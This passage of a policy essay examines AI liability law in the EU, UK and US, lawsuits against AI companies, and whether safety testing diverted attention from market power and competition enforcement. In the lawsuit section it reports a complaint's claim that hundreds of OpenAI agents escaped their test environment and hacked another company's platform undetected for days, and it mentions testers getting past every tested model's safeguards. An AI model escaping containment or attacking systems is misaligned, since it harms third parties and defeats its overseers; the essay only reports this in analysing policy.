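None of these proposals has become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. The bill will expire when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats won control of Congress in November, so the next versions of these proposals could be quite different.

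### Why Europe dropped its directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022, more than a year before the first safety institute opened. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but the directive would have made this easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some circumstances could have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harmful output.

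The directive would also have tied compensation to safety rules. If the provider of a high-risk system had failed to meet certain duties under the AI Act, such as those on accuracy and robustness, the claimant could have used that failure to get the presumption, which would have made the provider easier to sue.

In its February 2025 work programme, the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because there was "no foreseeable agreement". Several national governments had doubted that Europe needed it alongside its new product liability rules, industry groups had lobbied against it, and the Commission was trying to cut regulation. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, blamed pressure from technology companies. He may well have been right, but those companies were arguing against regulation in general, and the proposal's opponents did not need to claim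 that model testing had made compensation unnecessary.

A critic can still point out that the EU kept its duties to test the most capable models but dropped the directive that would have helped people sue. However, in 2024 it adopted a stricter Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Under it, the customer with the damaged liver could claim for a defective chatbot without proving that anyone was careless. A court would presume the chatbot defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. European liability law for AI is therefore stronger than when the testing duties were first proposed, though weaker than the Commission once intended.

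### What Britain has done

The British government wrote in its AI white paper of March 2023 that it was too soon to make decisions about liability. The taskforce that became UK AISI launched a month later, so the institute can't have caused the government to put off the question. It might have made later ministers more comfortable with the delay, but they have also delayed a law on testing, and the institute is hardly a substitute for that law.

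Work on liability has continued at the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales. In July 2025 it published a discussion paper, *AI and the Law*, which warned of "liability gaps", meaning cases in which AI does harm and no person or company is legally responsible. The paper said such gaps might open because a system can act in ways that nobody intended or foresaw, because its workings may be too obscure for anyone to trace the cause of a mistake, or because many companies may have contributed to it. It also raised the possibility of treating some AI systems as legal persons that could be sued, but did not recommend this.

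The Law Commission made no proposals in that paper, but it is also reviewing the 1987 Act, partly to decide how the law should treat software and AI. Both projects deal with weaknesses in the law that predate UK AISI. The institute's work could help with one of these weaknesses, because an expert who has spent years testing models may be able to tell a court whether a developer should have foreseen a failure.

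### The lawsuits that followed

People have continued to sue AI companies since the institutes were set up. Tech Justice Law, an organisation that brings such cases, lists active claims in 2026 against OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, which makes chatbots that play characters. In one, a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies over the death of her teenage son. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, including one that the chatbot was a defective product.

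In June 2026, Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* reported a suit against OpenAI over a teenager's fatal overdose and a suit by the state of Florida. The Florida Attorney General also named Sam Altman personally in the state's complaint, alleging that he had directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies.

These cases are evidence against the idea that official testing has prevented claimants from going to court. They also show that the institutes' main work offers such claimants little help. The private claims are about what chatbots told vulnerable people over days or months of conversation, which a test of whether a model can break into a network does not address. Studies of AI in use might help. An institute that had measured how chatbots respond to teenagers in distress could have given the companies and the courts a much better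 idea of what was foreseeable.

The most ambitious lawsuit so far seeks to stop new AI models rather than win compensation. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They asked a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). A day later, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response, according to the blog post *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

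The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties seek a court order against unlawful or unfair business practices, but not damages. They don't have to prove that a particular model injured a particular person, but they must show that they lost money or property themselves. That may be difficult for organisations whose complaint is mostly about future harm.

The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by Irreplaceable Education Fund and others, opens with incidents and the companies' own statements to show that the danger is foreseeable. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked another company's platform, and according to the complaint OpenAI didn't discover this until days later. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes very badly at about 25%.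 When executives say such things in public, a claimant hardly needs a government test to prove that they knew of a general risk, but a test could still show that they knew of a specific one.

The complaint also cites a share registration document from that week, in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Liability is limited in such cases because a company can't pay out more than it has. In the invented hospital case, a developer with only £100 million to lose would face an expected cost of £1 million from a 1% chance of an attack, however much the hospitals lost. It would save money by leaving out the £2 million safeguard, even though doing so would be negligent under Hand's formula.

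Large developers have far more than £100 million, but the catastrophes they describe would cost far more than £500 million. The threat of having to pay compensation is too weak to deter harm on that scale, so governments have good reason to act beforehand, whether by testing, licensing or both. By contrast, either company could easily afford to pay the pharmacy's customer, but cyber tests won't help her prove that it should.

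## Did testing draw attention away from market power?

AI Now thinks the main problem with the AI industry is market power, such as a company's ownership of the cloud computers that its rivals have to rent. It also thinks that checking AI systems one at a time distracts governments from this problem. Model tests and liability law do little about such power, since a company can compensate everyone its chatbot injures and still own those computers.

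### AI Now's argument against audits

The AI Now Institute made the argument most fully in April 2023. *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* discussed the checks that companies and legislators were adopting for hiring software, social media feeds and similar systems. It argued that audits usually examine technical performance, such as whether a system is biased or leaks private data, but seldom look at the system in actual use and mostly ignore how the company makes its money.

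Audits are also procedures, which make a company inspect, document or disclose something. A bright-line rule, such as a ban on cloud providers buying stakes in AI developers, forbids something outright. Companies can treat procedures as a cost of doing business, and the largest have almost limitless money and staff for them. Industry therefore objects less to audits than to bright-line rules, so audits are easier to get into law. In 2022, an official of the US Chamber of Commerce told Congress that prescriptive regulation was premature and that business supported voluntary frameworks like NIST's.

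AI Now concluded that campaigners and officials were putting so much effort into audits that they neglected structural remedies, which change how much power a company has. It accepted that audits can reveal useful information about secretive companies.

That conclusion has less support than the steps before it. To show where effort was going, AI Now cited several organisations' work on audits, including a 2020 report co-written by the Ada Lovelace Institute. (People who cite the two organisations together against the safety institutes rarely mention this.) But the fact that people were working on audits doesn't show that they would otherwise have worked on monopolies.

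### When the government does the testing

Some of the argument applies to the institutes. A cyber test measures a model's technical performance, not who owns the chips it runs on. AI Now also warned that companies could choose which researchers got their data and review findings before publication. Developers have similar powers over some voluntary tests.

Other parts of AI Now's critique don't fit UK AISI. AI Now was worried about companies that audit themselves or hire a consultancy, which can steer an audit towards the harms that threaten its client least. The government, not the developer, pays UK AISI's testers, and they have published results that embarrassed developers. AI Now also objected that audits leave the work to those with the fewest resources, such as academics and the communities that AI harms. That objection hardly applies to UK AISI, which has £66 million a year. UK AISI's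 tests are also free and voluntary, so they place little procedural burden on developers.

AI Now viewed inspections more favourably when regulators suspected a particular breach of the law. One of its examples was the Australian competition regulator's examination of Trivago, a hotel price comparison website. Trivago advertised that it would find people the cheapest rooms, but its algorithm gave heavy weight to how much booking sites paid for each click. Examining the algorithm exposed the business model, and a court found that the company had misled its customers.

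So a regulator can use a technical test to investigate how a company makes its money. The Australian regulator had a law to enforce, and AI Now noted that such inspections also draw on other evidence, including testimony from executives. UK AISI has no such law to enforce and can't summon executives to testify.

### Kak at Bletchley

Amba Kak, AI Now's executive director, attended the Bletchley Park summit on 2 November 2023, when Rishi Sunak announced the agreement on testing models before release. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) called the momentum towards independent testing "great to see" but warned that the agreement would stay fragile until legislators put it into law. She also wanted enforceable consequences for the harms that tests revealed.

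In her speech, she told the government leaders and executives that they risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors" over the economy and social institutions. She argued that bigger models need more computing power and data, and that few companies control either. Nvidia had a near monopoly on chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated cloud services.

Kak complained that the people at the summit weren't discussing market power, but she did not say that testing had caused this neglect. She told the room that momentum on competition was building elsewhere. President Biden's executive order, issued that week, had asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to consider rules on fair competition in AI, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had reported on the market for large models. According to the AI Now Institute, Kak was one of three civil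 society representatives at the table. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists nine companies at the session on testing, counting Google and Google DeepMind as one.

In May 2024, AI Now came closer to claiming that testing had drawn attention away from market power. After a group of American senators published a roadmap for AI policy, Kak and Myers West complained in a statement that momentum to regulate AI had been "diverted into a closed door industry-dominated process". But they were describing nine private forums that the senators had held, not a testing programme. They also wanted to require developers to show that products are safe before releasing them, which would take a great deal of testing.

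A year later, in *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argued for asking whether OpenAI's power, linked to Microsoft's, is good for society, rather than whether one AI system or application is good or bad. Their objection applies to studies of AI in use as well as to model tests. An institute that followed the Ada Lovelace Institute's advice and spent a year watching officials use a chatbot would learn a lot about the chatbot but very little about who owns the cloud service behind it. The combined critique treats research on use and action on market power as complementary, but they would also compete for money and attention.

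Brennan and colleagues thanked Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute for contributions or feedback, so at least one person there knew the argument well.

### What the Lords thought ministers had neglected

*Large language models and generative AI* (2024), by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, provides the best evidence that political attention moved. The committee heard from 41 expert witnesses and traced how the British government's priorities changed during 2023 as the taskforce turned towards safety. In July ministers disbanded the AI Council, which had advised them on AI's growth and use, and in September they disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. By November the taskforce's work on public sector adoption and national capability had moved elsewhere in the department.

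The committee concluded that attention was "shifting too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". Viscount Camrose, the AI minister at the time, had told the inquiry that the government disbanded its advisers to be more agile, not because it was losing interest in responsible innovation.

But the committee thought ministers were mainly neglecting the promotion of AI. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who complained of a "tunnel of safety and security risks", said that work on skills, adoption by industry and help for disrupted sectors was slipping. None of this is action against monopolies, and some of it would have brought the largest developers more customers.

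The committee discussed market power in a different part of its work, together with regulatory capture. It feared that officials who relied on a small circle of industry experts might write rules that kept new competitors out. Among other remedies, it proposed making competition an explicit aim of AI policy and measuring how each new policy or standard affects it. It also called it naive to rely on voluntary commitments and recommended compulsory safety tests for high-risk models. The committee evidently thought that a government could both test models and protect competition.

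Spending doesn't suggest that safety testing dominated AI policy either. Donelan (2024), then the technology secretary, told the committee that the government had invested more than £3.5 billion in AI over a decade, including £100 million for the institute. That is about 3%, although the institute was only a few months old and expected about £400 million by the end of the decade. The committee's chair, Stowell (2024), contrasted that sum and the prime minister's personal attention with the neglect of copyright, not of market power.

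### Do tests cost small companies more?

Testing might strengthen the largest developers even if it takes no attention away from competition, for example by imposing the same fixed costs on small and large companies. If the law required £2 million of tests for every new model, it would add 40% to the cost of a £5 million model and 0.4% to the cost of a £500 million one. A large developer might welcome such a law because it would lose little and some rivals might give up.

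Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, warned the Lords committee that talk of speculative risks would help large companies become a "government-protected cartel". The firm invests in start-ups, so it has a financial interest in opposing rules on them. The committee itself noted, citing data protection law, that uniform rules can burden small businesses disproportionately.

UK AISI's tests are a poor example of the problem, because they are voluntary and free. A developer still has to provide engineers and secure access, but one that can't spare them can decline. Compulsory tests would impose a burden, which legislators can limit by exempting smaller companies. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million a year in revenue, and the EU's apply to models above a certain level of capability, which it usually judges by the computing power used to train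 them. Few companies small enough to be exempt work at the frontier anyway. The Lords committee cited an estimate that building and maintaining the infrastructure for a large language model cost $300–600 million, so £2 million of tests would add little.

Inflection AI's history suggests that AI start-ups face more pressure from their dependence on large technology companies than from government testing. Inflection was one of the nine companies at the Bletchley session. Less than five months later, Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff. Inflection had faced no compulsory British test, but it needed huge amounts of computing power and a way to reach customers, both of which Microsoft had. When Brennan and colleagues considered the American case against Google, they similarly concluded that AI start-ups can't grow or find customers without the largest technology companies'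 infrastructure.

UK AISI's free testing software, Inspect, should favour small companies. If building an equivalent would cost £500,000, saving that amount matters far more to a company with 20 staff than to Google. But there are no good figures on how many small developers use Inspect, or whether it has helped any of them compete. They would also still have to pay for computing and for experts who can judge, say, whether a model's chemistry advice is dangerous. So the benefit is probably real but small, like the costs that voluntary testing imposes now.

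### Does a test work as an endorsement?

Testing might also help large developers by making them look trustworthy. The German Marshall Fund's 2022 paper *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, by Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu, describes how a poor audit lets a company claim credit without doing the work. One of its examples concerns the regular outside assessments that American regulators often require of companies that have broken privacy promises. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against its services several times during the period assessed.

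This would harm competition only if customers trusted tested companies more and rivals couldn't get tested. The second condition partly holds. UK AISI concentrates on the most capable models, so a small company with a safe but less capable model may never be tested. Even an alarming result can attract customers. When UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated network attack, some businesses will have concluded that Anthropic had the best model.

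There is much less evidence on whether customers respond. Showing that they do would take something like a survey of people who buy AI for companies, or public contracts that favour models an institute has tested, and neither seems to exist for UK AISI. Its results could also put customers off, since it has reported getting past the safeguards of every model it tested.

The American centre provides a clearer example of official results that helped developers. In September 2025 it published a comparison in which models from the Chinese company DeepSeek did worse than American ones on performance and security. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented it as proof of American dominance and a reason not to rely on foreign AI. The findings may have been accurate, but a cabinet minister used a government test to recommend American companies' products over a competitor's.

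In Britain, Donelan told the Lords that Google DeepMind and OpenAI endorsed the government's approach to AI, and offered this as evidence that the approach was succeeding.

### What competition authorities did from 2023 to 2026

If testing had displaced action on market power, competition authorities should have become less active in AI after the institutes opened, or less active than they had planned. The timing in Britain does not fit this well. Ministers introduced a bill giving the CMA new powers over the largest technology companies on 25 April 2023, the day after they announced £100 million for the taskforce, and Parliament passed it in May 2024. UK AISI still has no law of its own, so competition policy has gained more of the legal backing that matters most to critics than testing has.

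The CMA was also building up its technical staff. It told the Lords committee that it had 32 data scientists, data engineers and technologists, and planned to add 11 more specialists. UK AISI had 23 technical researchers in February 2024. The CMA's staff cover every market in the country, so few of them can have been working on AI developers, but AISI's testing hadn't stopped the CMA from hiring.

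The authority examined Microsoft's deals with OpenAI, Mistral and Inflection, and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. It blocked none of them, in most cases because it decided that the deal wasn't a merger it could review. That is a limit of merger law and is unrelated to how models are tested.

The CMA's new powers have produced more. They let it give a company "strategic market status" in a particular activity and then set rules for how the company behaves there. Google received this status for search in October 2025. Just over a year later, the authority had imposed two requirements on Google and was still considering a third (Wraight, *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*, 2026). The third would let people choose their search service on Android phones and in the Chrome browser (Competition and Markets Authority, *CMA strengthens proposals allowing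 people choice over their search service*, 2026). The authority now wants the options to include AI assistants, because people increasingly use services such as ChatGPT instead of search engines (Telecompaper, *UK wants Google to add AI assistants to Android*). OpenAI would clearly benefit, so competition policy can favour a large developer too.

In October 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority's *Proposed decision* (2026) extended the approach to Microsoft's business software. *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the authority is concerned about how hard it is to switch suppliers and is examining whether Microsoft's bundling harms rivals to its AI assistant, Copilot. These concerns are very close to what AI Now means by market power.

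The European Union had a digital competition law before it had an AI law. The main duties under its Digital Markets Act took effect in March 2024. The Commission opened investigations into Meta's rules for rival chatbots on WhatsApp and Google's use of publishers' material for AI in December 2025, four months after the AI law's duties on testing the most capable models took effect.

The US executive order that told NIST to write guidance on testing also addressed competition, which Kak praised. The FTC began an inquiry into partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers in January 2024. That August a judge ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, and in April 2025 another ruled against it over advertising technology. Brennan and colleagues hoped these cases would lead to break-ups, and also counted the government's case against Meta as a win. But in September 2025 the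 judge in the search case declined to make Google sell Chrome, partly because AI chatbots had started to compete with search, although he restricted the deals Google could make to promote its own chatbot. Meta won its case two months later.

Competition authorities were active in all three places, but critics are right that the companies controlling the chips and cloud services behind AI have so far kept most of their power. The causes on record are narrow merger laws, slow procedures and judges who weren't persuaded. No authority has said that it dropped a case because an institute was testing the company's models.

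### Whose job is it?

Defenders say that market power was never the institutes' responsibility. This is reasonable, since a measurement laboratory is poorly suited to running a monopoly case. When Stowell pressed her on competition, Donelan wrote in a letter of 16 May 2024 that the new law would let the CMA deal with entrenched market power in AI, while the institute "will not determine government regulation".

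Critics can answer that having a separate competition agency doesn't stop AI safety from drawing ministers' attention away from market power. A prime minister has time for only a few subjects, and in 2023 Sunak chose to hold a summit on AI safety. The CMA investigates independently, but ministers choose its chair and tell it their priorities. An authority taking on Google or Microsoft needs to know the government will support it when those companies complain.

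That support did weaken in Britain, but because ministers were focused on economic growth rather than safety. In January 2025 they removed the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, because they wanted regulators to do more for growth. His interim replacement, Doug Gurr, had run Amazon's British business. The following month the same government, again focused on growth, took "safety" out of the institute's name.

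The summits changed in a similar way. In the opinion piece *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, Nadesalingam, a doctoral researcher and consultant, complains that they have moved from safeguards towards the "razzmatazz" of a trade fair. If safety testing had kept market power off the agenda, market power should have become more prominent as safety faded. It did, very slightly, in the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025, which included avoiding market concentration among its aims, but Britain and the United States didn't sign it.

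The Lords had also wanted officials to check the effect on competition before adopting a policy or technical standard, and Stowell repeated the request in May 2024. Donelan replied that competition was already a core objective of the government's plan for digital regulation, but she did not promise the check. Its absence makes little difference while UK AISI's tests are voluntary. But if Parliament makes them compulsory, someone will have to decide which companies they cover and who pays, and some of the smaller companies might have left the market by the time the CMA could investigate the effects.
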